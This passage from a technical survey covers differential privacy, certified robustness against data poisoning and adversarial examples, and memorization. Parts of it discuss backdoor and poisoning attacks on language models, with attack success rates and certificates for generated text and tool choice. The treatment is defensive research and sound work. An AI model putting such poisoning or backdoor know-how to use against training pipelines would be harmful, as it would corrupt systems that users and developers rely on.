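The required ε depends on how rare the behaviour is without the attack. If a harmful response to the trigger would otherwise have a probability of one in a million, and the developer wants to keep it below 1%, the attack must not multiply that probability by more than 10,000, or about e^9.2. This limits ε to 9.2/250 ≈ 0.037 for 250 sequences and 0.022 for 410. With VaultGemma's δ, the additive term is negligible at these values. These limits are roughly 50 to 90 times smaller than VaultGemma's ε.

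Group privacy gives an upper limit on what the worst possible attacker could do, but a limit above 1 does not show how well an actual attack would work. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to classify sentiment on 67,349 short texts, some of them poisoned. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label.

| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
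|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned records, the group-privacy factor is about 10^29 at ε = 1 and 10^233 at ε = 8. Both are too large to give a useful guarantee, and the bound at ε = 8 is even weaker than VaultGemma's. Private training still almost eliminated the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy by up to 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1.

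Waheed and colleagues say that the pattern follows the group-privacy bound, because protection fades as the group grows. But the bound doesn't explain the results very well, since its exponent is eight times larger at ε = 8 than at ε = 1 and the attack's success hardly changes. Clipping may explain more, because it limits how far a few unusual records can pull the model at either ε, and they cite an earlier analysis that attributes the protection to clipping alone. They also tested only one attack, and an attack designed against private training might do better.

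### From privacy to a certified prediction

A robustness certificate is a proof that a given prediction will stay the same under any permitted change to the data. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) notes that privacy-based guarantees usually concern an overall measure such as accuracy. Such guarantees help little against backdoors, which barely affect accuracy on ordinary inputs. However, *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) also applies group privacy to single predictions.

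Suppose a training algorithm satisfies pure ε-differential privacy and produces a model that labels a certain image correctly in 99% of runs. After k training records are changed, the probability of a wrong label is at most 0.01 × e^(kε). If k is less than 3.91/ε, this probability is below ½, so the majority prediction across runs is still correct. This guarantee covers up to 39 changed records at ε = 0.1, but only one at ε = 2.

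Group privacy gives a loose bound here because it adds up the worst cases for k separate changes. Comparing the output distributions before and after all k changes directly gives a tighter one. Suppose the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to its output, and changing one record can shift that output by at most a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. At δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives ε ≈ 0.34, and group privacy certifies the same 99% prediction against 11 changes. The direct comparison certifies it against 23, because k changes shift the output by at most k/10 standard deviations, and raising a probability from 1% to 50% requires a shift of 2.33 standard deviations.

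*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) makes this kind of direct comparison for private gradient descent. It computes the smallest valid δ for every ε, instead of using a single (ε, δ) pair, and combines the results over all training steps. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), this certifies higher accuracy than earlier accounting for the same algorithm. The developer still has to train many models to estimate how often they predict each label.

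### Voting over separate parts of the data

In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020, a fixed rule assigns every record to one of N parts, a separate model trains on each part, and the models vote. Adding or removing a record affects only one part and therefore changes at most one vote. This bound doesn't require noise, and it holds even if a single poisoned record completely controls its model.

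Suppose 500 models vote on an image, with 320 votes for "cat", 150 for "dog" and 30 for other labels. With one record, an attacker can at most turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 170 by two. After 84 such changes "cat" still leads by 236 to 234, and the 85th produces a tie. In general, a prediction is certified against k changes if its lead is at least 2k + 1. A developer therefore needs at least 501 models to certify a prediction against 250 poisoned documents, and with exactly 501, all of them must agree.

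*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* also describes this scheme in terms of privacy. Picking one of the N models at random is a randomized algorithm, and k changes to the data alter at most k of the N possible outputs, so the output distributions are at most k/N apart in total variation. This is a differential privacy guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = k/N, which is nearly worthless for protecting individuals because it permits publishing a randomly chosen record. It works well against poisoning because a majority vote needs only the total variation distance to be small, and that distance grows only in proportion to k, whereas the group-privacy factor grows exponentially. For large k, this weaker form of stability therefore gives a better certificate than differential privacy.

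Models can also train on random samples that overlap. If each model trains on 100 records drawn from 60,000, of which 250 are poisoned, it has a 34% chance of training on any poisoned records. The poisoning then cannot overturn a label that wins more than about 84% of the votes. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine this sampling with noise on the features and labels. Their certificates can then account for limits on both how many records the attacker may alter and how far.

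Voting leaves each model with much less training data. Models trained on 100 records each may be too inaccurate for a strong majority to be reliable.

### Bounds carried through every training step

Abstract Gradient Training, a method by Sosnin and colleagues, certifies a single model. It fixes the order of the records, the starting parameters and the training algorithm's settings. It then tracks, for each parameter, an interval containing every value the parameter could reach under any permitted change to the data.

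1. At the start, each interval is a single point.
2. For each record in a batch, compute upper and lower bounds on every entry of the gradient, given the current intervals.
3. Assume that the attacker replaces the n records whose removal does the most damage. Clipping limits each entry of a replacement's gradient to between −κ and κ.
4. Update both ends of every interval with the worst possible average gradients, and move on to the next batch.

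If the model gives the same prediction for all parameters within the final intervals, that prediction is certified. With n = 60 and batch size b = 6,000, the replacements can directly change each entry of the average gradient by at most 2nκ/b = 0.02κ. But the intervals also widen because the gradients depend on uncertain parameters, much as early differences compound in the analysis of non-convex gradient descent. Step 3 widens them further by letting the attacker choose different records for each parameter. Large batches and short training runs therefore give the best results.

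In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a small network to recognize a rare abnormality in retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from the new class. The certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning as long as no more than about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the new class, could be wrong.

Voting gave stronger certificates on MNIST than Abstract Gradient Training in every reported comparison. It used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. The MNIST certificates covered only changes to labels, and each image was first compressed to 32 numbers.

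The same intervals can be used for unlearning and privacy. For unlearning, step 3 removes records without replacing them. A prediction certified against n removals would stay the same if the developer retrained without those records, so the model could remain in use while deletion requests accumulate.

A certificate shows how little noise is needed to make a prediction private. If a yes-or-no prediction stays the same when up to n′ training examples are replaced, an ε-differentially private answer needs noise of scale 6e^(−εn′/6)/ε. For ε = 2 and n′ = 15, the scale is 0.02, compared with 0.5 for Laplace noise that allows for the worst possible dataset. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of noise have different shapes. The guarantee covers one answer at a time, and the values of ε add up over repeated queries. As in the reductions for statistical estimators, robustness to many changes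 reduces the noise that privacy requires.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so if an attacker changes the first token, a certificate computed for the original beginning no longer applies to the rest. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any of them generates the next, which makes a passage as secure as its least secure token.

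Stability here is the guarantee that no token changes, while validity is the guarantee that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to certify. Suppose that 20 models vote on the next token, with 13 votes for A, 5 for B and 2 for a harmful token H. A leads B by 8 votes, so A still wins if the attacker changes up to three votes. But the attacker would have to move six votes from A to H to make H win, so H can't win with five or fewer changes.

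The largest test used an assistant that chooses which software tool to call. A dataset of 50,000 examples was split into 500 parts of 100, and a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, was fine-tuned on each part. The copies then voted on which tool to call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to produce a different valid tool call. On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median to 163 examples.

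The certificates were weaker for preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that people prefer. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the first token was provably safe with 20 parts.

| Model | No change, 1 record | No change, 9 records | No harmful token, 1 record | No harmful token, 9 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 100% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 100% | 26.2% |
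| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 100% | 38.6% |

Plain voting provably kept an average of about six tokens per response unchanged when one record was poisoned, and at most half a token when nine were. Actual attacks were much less successful than these limits allow. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover, voting cut the success rate of one attack on OLMo-1B from 48.9% to 5.7%.

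These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could pass to every voter, and the experiments of Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning won't reliably remove it. Extending the guarantee to 250 documents in the pretraining data would take at least 501 separately pretrained models. If VaultGemma's 13-trillion-token dataset were divided among them, each would get about 26 billion tokens, enough for a model with 1.3 billion parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would then have to run all 501 models to generate each token.

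## Perturbed test inputs: adversarial examples and randomized smoothing

An attacker who can't reach the training data may still be able to change the inputs to a trained model. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, mention a small sticker that makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a yield sign. The training set and the model's parameters stay fixed, so robustness here requires a single model f to give the same answer for x and every x′ close to x.

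For images, closeness usually means Euclidean distance, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 lets an attacker turn one value from black to white, or change each of 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255.

### An image as a dataset

The definition of differential privacy works for any input and any notion of neighbouring inputs. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as the dataset and its pixels as the records, and call two images neighbours if they are at most a distance L apart. They add random noise inside the classifier to make it (ε, δ)-differentially private in this sense.

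Suppose the noisy classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the prediction is the label with the highest average score. Let s₁ be the average score of the winning label on x, and s₂ that of the runner-up. By the same integral that shows that privacy implies uniform stability, moving to a neighbouring image leaves the winner with at least (s₁ − δ)/e^ε and gives any other label at most e^ε s₂ + δ. The prediction therefore can't change if

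s₁ > e^(2ε) s₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

With s₁ = 0.9, s₂ = 0.1 and δ = 0, this holds for any ε below 1.10. A positive δ makes the condition harder to meet. The certificate can be wrong only because the average scores are estimated from a limited number of noisy runs, not because δ is positive.

The noise can be added to the pixels or after an early layer of the network, and by post-processing the guarantee extends through all later layers. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise in a small separate network placed before an existing classifier. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and with a certificate for the given distance, was 60% at a distance of 0.1. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

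### The exact radius for Gaussian noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest distance that this kind of argument can certify when the noise is Gaussian. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify x, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, many times over, and g(x) is the label that f gives most often. Let p₁ be the probability of that label and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change shorter than

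R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The proof looks for the classifier f that would make a change of length r most damaging.

1. The change moves the centre of the cloud of noisy images by r. The worst f gives the winning label to points that are likely under the original cloud but unlikely under the shifted one.
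2. For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio of these likelihoods depends only on the position along the direction of the shift. The worst region for the winning label is therefore everything on one side of a plane perpendicular to the shift. To contain a share p₁ of the original cloud, the region must extend σΦ⁻¹(p₁) beyond x.
3. The centre of the shifted cloud is r closer to the plane, so the winning label keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ).
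4. By the same reasoning, any other label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). The winner stays ahead as long as r is less than R.

For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With the standard privacy formula for Gaussian noise, the condition of Lecuyer and colleagues certifies about 0.20 for the same values. No method can certify more than 0.64 from these probabilities alone, because a linear classifier can have exactly these probabilities and change its answer just beyond R.

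Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, using the best σ for each distance.

| Distance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

These distances are small. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one level out of 255 moves the image a distance of 1.5.

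Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit for p₁. This took 110 seconds per image and gave a certificate with at most a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. The theorem holds for any f, but f also has to classify noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images.

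### Privacy as a hypothesis test

Lecuyer and colleagues called their method PixelDP. Cohen and colleagues renamed it randomized smoothing because their proof doesn't involve differential privacy, but the two theories coincide if differential privacy is defined in terms of hypothesis testing.

Suppose an observer sees the output of a randomized algorithm and has to decide whether the input was X or X′. If the observer wrongly rejects X with probability a, let T(a) be the lowest achievable probability of wrongly accepting X when the input was X′. A high T means that the two inputs are hard to tell apart. A definition called f-differential privacy sets a lower limit on this whole curve for all neighbouring inputs. For Gaussian noise and two inputs a distance r apart, the curve is

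T(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r/σ).

A classifier is a test of this kind, which accepts X whenever it outputs the winning label. It outputs that label on X with probability p₁, so a = 1 − p₁. It therefore outputs the same label on X′ with probability at least T(1 − p₁) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), which is the expression in step 3 above.

A single (ε, δ) pair gives only a crude lower bound on the curve T, but the full set of pairs determines it exactly. If δ(ε) is the smallest valid δ for each ε, then T(a) is the maximum over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − δ(ε) − a). *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* shows this for neighbouring relations in general. Software that computes δ(ε) for a private algorithm can therefore also compute the algorithm's best robustness certificate.

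### Certifying against training and test changes together

A backdoor attacker changes some training records and later adds a trigger to the test input, so a certificate must cover both changes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* treats training and prediction as two randomized steps and composes their privacy guarantees.

Suppose 100 models are trained on separate parts of the data, and a randomly chosen model labels a noisy copy of the test image correctly with probability 0.9, where σ = 0.5. An attacker who adds or removes 10 records controls at most 10 of the models. In the worst case those 10 were always right, so the other 90 were right with probability 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. These 90 must still supply more than half of all votes, so more than 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 of their votes must be correct. The certified radius at test time is therefore 0.5 × [Φ⁻¹(0.89) − Φ⁻¹(0.56)] ≈ 0.54, compared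 with 0.64 without the attacker.

Private gradient descent gives a different trade-off. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, each batch has about 128 of the 50,000 images, and the noise is three times the clipping length. Over ten passes through the data, the effect is close to adding Gaussian noise once, and each changed record shifts the outcome by about 0.053 standard deviations. The squares of the shifts from training and from the test image add, so with k changed records the prediction is safe if (0.053k)² + (r/σ)² is below Φ⁻¹(p₁)², which is 1.64 in this example.

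| Records added or removed | Radius with 100 voting models | Radius with private gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.25 | none |
| 40 | none | none |

The table assumes that both methods reach a 90% vote. In practice, training each of the 100 models on only 500 images reduces accuracy, and so does the noise in private training. The better method is the one that loses less accuracy.

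Rose and Oprea certify predictions against a more limited attacker, who can move some training images and the test image by a distance of up to 1 each but can't change labels. In telling MNIST's handwritten 1s from 7s, their method keeps a certified accuracy above 45% when 2% of the training images are poisoned. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set, certifies almost no predictions when more than 0.5% of the images are poisoned.

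The difference comes from how the changes add up. Two percent of the roughly 13,000 training images is 260, and moving each by 1 moves the dataset by √260 ≈ 16. To certify that distance, RAB would need noise with a standard deviation of about 7 even if 99% of its votes agreed, though pixel values only run from 0 to 1. A model trained on 100 randomly chosen images gets about two poisoned ones, which together move its data by only 1.4. Even so, 45% of the test digits is a low share for a very easy task, and Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for their MNIST experiments.

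### Private training does not make predictions robust

Private training and smoothing rely on the same inequality, but a guarantee for one doesn't imply a guarantee for the other. Lecuyer and colleagues call the two uses "completely different and orthogonal". A network that has stored its entire training set can still have a smoothing certificate for every test image. An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly private, but the fixed model it outputs may change its prediction when a single pixel changes.

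Noise that protects training records can make predictions less robust. Consider a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs that labels x by the sign of w·x. The distance from x to the nearest input with the other label is |w·x|/‖w‖. Suppose that w has length 1, x has length 10 and w·x = 1, so the distance is 1. Private training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each weight. The score w·x then varies by only about 0.2, so the label almost always stays correct and ordinary accuracy would not reveal a loss of robustness. But the noise vector has length 2, which raises the length of w to about 2.2 and cuts the distance to about 0.45.

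A model can still have both privacy and robustness guarantees. Smoothing a privately trained model uses only the model and fresh noise, so it preserves the privacy guarantee by post-processing. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to any base classifier, including a privately trained one. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combines both guarantees in one training method and takes its robustness condition from PixelDP. The combination reduces accuracy because it adds noise from two sources.

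### Robust training can reveal more about the training data

The most common defence without a certificate is adversarial training. At each step, the developer searches for a small change to each training image that raises the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered image.

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested whether such defences affect privacy, using membership inference attacks, which guess whether a given record was in a model's training set. An attack's advantage is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the 50% of random guessing. They tested three forms of adversarial training and three defences that minimize a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The attacker's advantage was up to 4.5 times as large against defended models as against undefended ones on Yale Face (portraits),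 up to 2 times on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and up to 3.5 times on CIFAR-10.

Their explanation is that robust training is meant to keep predictions constant around every possible input but can enforce this only around the training images. One published robust model for CIFAR-10 is 99% accurate on its training images and 87% accurate on test images, compared with 100% and 95% for the undefended model. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model is right therefore has an advantage of 12 percentage points against the robust model and 5 against the undefended one. This advantage is the generalization gap in accuracy, which on average equals the replace-one stability of the training algorithm. Song and colleagues designed two stronger attacks for robust models. One examines the model's predictions on adversarially altered copies of a record, and the other uses verified worst-case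 predictions.

The reported ratios are maxima, and they depend on how good the attacks are. Song and Mittal (2020) showed in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* that earlier work may have severely underestimated membership risks. They improved simple attacks that don't require training a neural network, and used them to show that existing defences against membership inference were less effective than reported. Better attacks reveal more about both robust and ordinary models, so they could raise or lower the ratio between the two.

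Adversarial robustness and privacy tend to conflict under common training methods, but this is not a theorem. A developer can run private gradient descent on adversarially altered images. Each altered image depends only on its own record and the current parameters, so clipping its gradient still limits the record's effect, and ε stays the same. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, a membership attack on a single record has an advantage of at most 24.5 percentage points, with or without adversarial training.

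### Why adversarial training is less stable

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, derived upper and lower bounds on stability and attributed the poor stability of adversarial training to a loss that isn't differentiable everywhere. The adversarial loss is the maximum of the ordinary loss over all permitted changes to the input. A maximum of smooth functions can have kinks, but the stability proof for stochastic gradient descent relies on smoothness.

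In a linear model, for example, an attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can add 0.1|w| to the loss for each weight w. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on this term moves w by 0.01 towards zero. Suppose two training runs have weights of 0.001 and −0.001. After one step on the same record, the weights are −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018. If the loss is smooth and convex, the distance cannot grow in such a step as long as the step size is small enough.

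Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, measured this effect with an "approximate smoothness" condition, which lets the gradient jump by a fixed amount, proportional to the permitted perturbation, on top of its smooth change. Each step can then increase the distance between two runs by the step size times the jump, even when both use the same record, so this term has no factor of 1/n. With a step size of 0.001, a jump of 0.01, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and one pass over 100,000 records, the term adds 1 to the upper bound on γ, which is 0.002 for ordinary convex training. The true increase may be much smaller, because Xiao and colleagues find that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between √T and T, where T is the number of steps. Replacing T with √T in the example reduces the extra term from 1 to 0.003.

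Their analysis is consistent with robust overfitting, a known problem in which accuracy on adversarial test examples starts to fall as training continues. The analysis also predicts that stopping early and averaging parameters across steps make training more stable. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, applies the same per-step inequality without assuming convexity.

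The instability comes more from the steps gradient descent takes toward the minimizer than from the goal of robustness. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that the adversarial loss is still convex and L-Lipschitz if the ordinary loss is. The bound γ ≤ 2L²/(λn) for regularized learning uses only these two properties, so it also holds for the exact minimizer of a regularized adversarial loss. This argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because their ordinary loss isn't convex.

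*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to how the standard training attack uses the gradient's sign. The attack changes each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by that sign. If two nearly identical models have gradients of 0.0001 and −0.0001 at some pixel, the attack changes that pixel in opposite directions, and the models train on noticeably different images. If this explanation is right, a different attack could reduce robust overfitting without giving up adversarial training.

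### Robustness, generalization and model size

Robustness can also imply generalization, under a condition that Huan Xu and Shie Mannor introduced in *Robustness and Generalization* (2012). Divide the space of possible records into K cells. Suppose that whenever a new record falls in the same cell as a training record, the model's losses on the two differ by at most a. For a loss in [0,1], the generalization gap is then at most

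a + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 cells, 10,000 records and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.12. But dividing the range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels in two already gives 2^784 cells, so for images the bound is useless unless the data occupy very few of them. This helps to explain how adversarial training can make a model more robust and still widen its generalization gap.

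Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke linked robustness to model size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They considered models with p parameters that fit n noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, on inputs with d dimensions. For a broad class of input distributions, such a model's Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p). Fitting the data takes only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. Ignoring constants, a dataset of MNIST's size, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, would need 60,000 parameters to fit and 47 million to fit smoothly. A model with only 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28, so a small change to an image could change its output 28 times as much as in a smooth model. A large model can still be far from smooth, because the law gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

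## What stability costs: memorization and accuracy

Private training, voting and smoothing all tend to reduce accuracy. Better methods could recover some of that accuracy, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proved that some loss is unavoidable when the data contain many rare subgroups.

### The argument from rare subgroups

Photographs labelled "bird" show many species from many angles. A few combinations of species and angle are common, but most are rare. Feldman models data as a mixture of such subpopulations.

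1. A learner often can't predict the label of a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it.
2. A sample of n records contains many singletons, which are the only examples from their subpopulations.
3. Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n. Fitting one of these improves predictions for about 1/n of the population. Others come from far rarer subpopulations and are almost worthless.
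4. A single example doesn't reveal how common its subpopulation is, so the learner can't fit only the useful singletons.
5. If the other records don't determine a singleton's label, fitting it makes the prediction depend on that one record. A stable learner can't allow this.

Suppose half of a population consists of 500 subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in 1,000, and the other half consists of 500,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a million. A coin toss decides each subpopulation's label, 0 or 1. A sample of 1,000 records contains on average 184 singletons from the first half and about 500 from the second.

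The best learner stores every label in its sample and guesses the rest. Its expected error is 34.2%, because the subpopulations missing from the sample make up 68% of the population. A learner that also guesses on the singletons has an error of 43.4%. Almost all of the difference comes from the 184 useful singletons. Guessing on only the other 500 would add just 0.025 percentage points to the error, but the learner can't distinguish them from the useful ones.

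In general, each singleton that a learner gets wrong adds

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

to its expected error, where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. This is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the sample. In the example, τ₁ is about 0.27/n.

Now suppose the learner has uniform stability γ for the 0–1 loss, averaged over its random bits. Changing a singleton's label from 0 to 1 raises the probability of predicting 1 for it by at most γ. Since both labels are equally likely, the learner predicts a singleton's label correctly with probability at most (1 + γ)/2. For γ = 0.1, this limit adds at least 8.3 percentage points to the best achievable error. Under pure differential privacy, the probability of a correct prediction is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which adds at least 7.0 points at ε = 0.5 and 2.2 points at ε = 2.

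The extra error from guessing on singletons depends on how much of the population lies in subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n. In the example, it falls from 9.2 points to about 0.3 with 10,000 records, because the more common subpopulations now appear about ten times each. With a million records it returns to 9.2, because the rarer ones now appear about once each. Real data seem to have subpopulations at every frequency, so adding records doesn't remove the extra error as quickly. Feldman's main example uses Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 records and two labels, guessing on singletons adds 4 points to a best achievable error of 8.5%.

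For images, the theorem needs a further assumption. No photograph is likely to occur twice, so a learner could give the wrong label to every training image without affecting its true error. Feldman therefore assumes that fitting one example also changes the predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. Nearest-neighbour rules often behave this way, and he argues that neural networks probably do too. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far results showing that memorization is necessary extend to typical datasets.

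### Measuring memorization

Feldman defines the memorization of a training record as the probability that the model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability after training without that record. The average memorization over all records equals the expected generalization gap in accuracy, apart from a negligible difference in sample size.

Measuring memorization directly for 50,000 records would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For each record, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. About 32% of the training examples in ImageNet had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the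 same number at random. So the memorized examples were more useful than average, even though they included outliers and wrong labels.

The clearest evidence comes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these each depended on one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, reduced overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates, a flaw in the dataset, but in more than 80% of the pairs the effect on accuracy was below the level where duplicates dominate.

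*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

### Storing irrelevant details

A model can fit a record's label by storing little information about the record. However, *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) shows that for some tasks a model has to store nearly everything about many of its records to reach high accuracy.

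In one of their tasks, each record is a string of d bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of some positions, and the other bits are random. The learner has to name the cluster of a new string. Suppose d = 1,000 and each cluster fixes 100 positions. Two strings from the same cluster agree in about 550 positions, and strings from different clusters in about 500, with a standard deviation of 16. A learner with one example from a cluster can therefore recognize new members fairly well by comparing whole strings. It doesn't know which 100 positions matter, so it also has to keep the 900 irrelevant bits. Storing only half of the string would reduce the difference between the two averages from 3.2 standard deviations to 2.2.

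For tasks like this, Brown and colleagues prove that any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must store on the order of nd bits about its sample, a constant fraction of the sample's information. Much of it is irrelevant to the task. The requirement weakens as data accumulate, because with ten examples from a cluster, only about two of the 900 random positions would look fixed by chance. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also concludes that memorization is necessary for high-dimensional binary data when only one sample is relevant.

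The theorem gives a lower bound on how much information a model contains. It doesn't prove that an attacker could extract that information in a reasonable time, although Brown and colleagues did recover single examples from simple classifiers trained on synthetic data. Since differential privacy limits the information a model can contain about its sample, a private learner can't reach the best accuracy on these tasks. To do so, it would have to memorize unique examples from small subpopulations, which are also the records most likely to be sensitive.

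### Is stability necessary for generalization?

"Generalization" can mean a small generalization gap or a low true error, and uniform stability is not necessary for either. Suppose 99% of a population belongs to one easy subpopulation, and the rest is spread over so many tiny subpopulations with random labels that the same one rarely appears twice. A learner that stores the rare labels has γ = 1, because changing a stored label changes a prediction, but its gap is only half a percentage point. A low true error doesn't require a small gap either. A network that fits all its CIFAR-100 training labels and is 76% accurate on test images is far more accurate than guessing among 100 categories, but its gap is 24 points, so its average memorization is about 0.24.

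Researchers disagree about whether stability explains how large networks generalize, but uniform stability can't explain it for ordinary training. Feldman cites an experiment in which a standard algorithm had a training error of 9% and a true error of 99.9% on ImageNet with completely random labels. The expected gap between these errors is at most γ, so γ was at least about 0.91 for this algorithm. Because γ is a worst case over all datasets, it is just as large when the labels are correct, so it guarantees almost nothing in that case either.

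Stability on realistic data could still explain why a network has a small expected generalization gap, but only if someone can show why the training method is stable on such data. Otherwise the explanation just restates the small gap, since the replace-one identity implies that any network with a small expected gap is stable on average. Hardt and colleagues' theorem about short training runs is an attempt to show why training is stable, but its guarantees for non-convex losses are weak.

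Stability explains the small gaps of privately trained networks, but these networks are usually less accurate. Feldman cites private models that reach 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), while the same models trained without privacy reach 99.2% and 92.8%. He also argues that minimizing a bound on the gap can lead to choosing the wrong learner. In the example with 1,000 records, a bound that doesn't use the frequencies has to allow for all singletons being worthless. Minimizing it would therefore favour a learner that ignores them, which raises the error from 34.2% to 43.4%.

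Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, say it is unclear whether classical explanations for small generalization gaps apply to practical networks, and cite results on both sides. They focus on the size of the model class rather than on stability, but one of their objections applies to both. A small gap is useful only if the training error is also low, and no learner can achieve low training error on every problem without doing badly on new data from some of them. They argue that a full explanation must account for why networks favour the kinds of patterns found in real data. Their candidate is a preference for short programs, for which they offer preliminary evidence.

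### The cost for a language model

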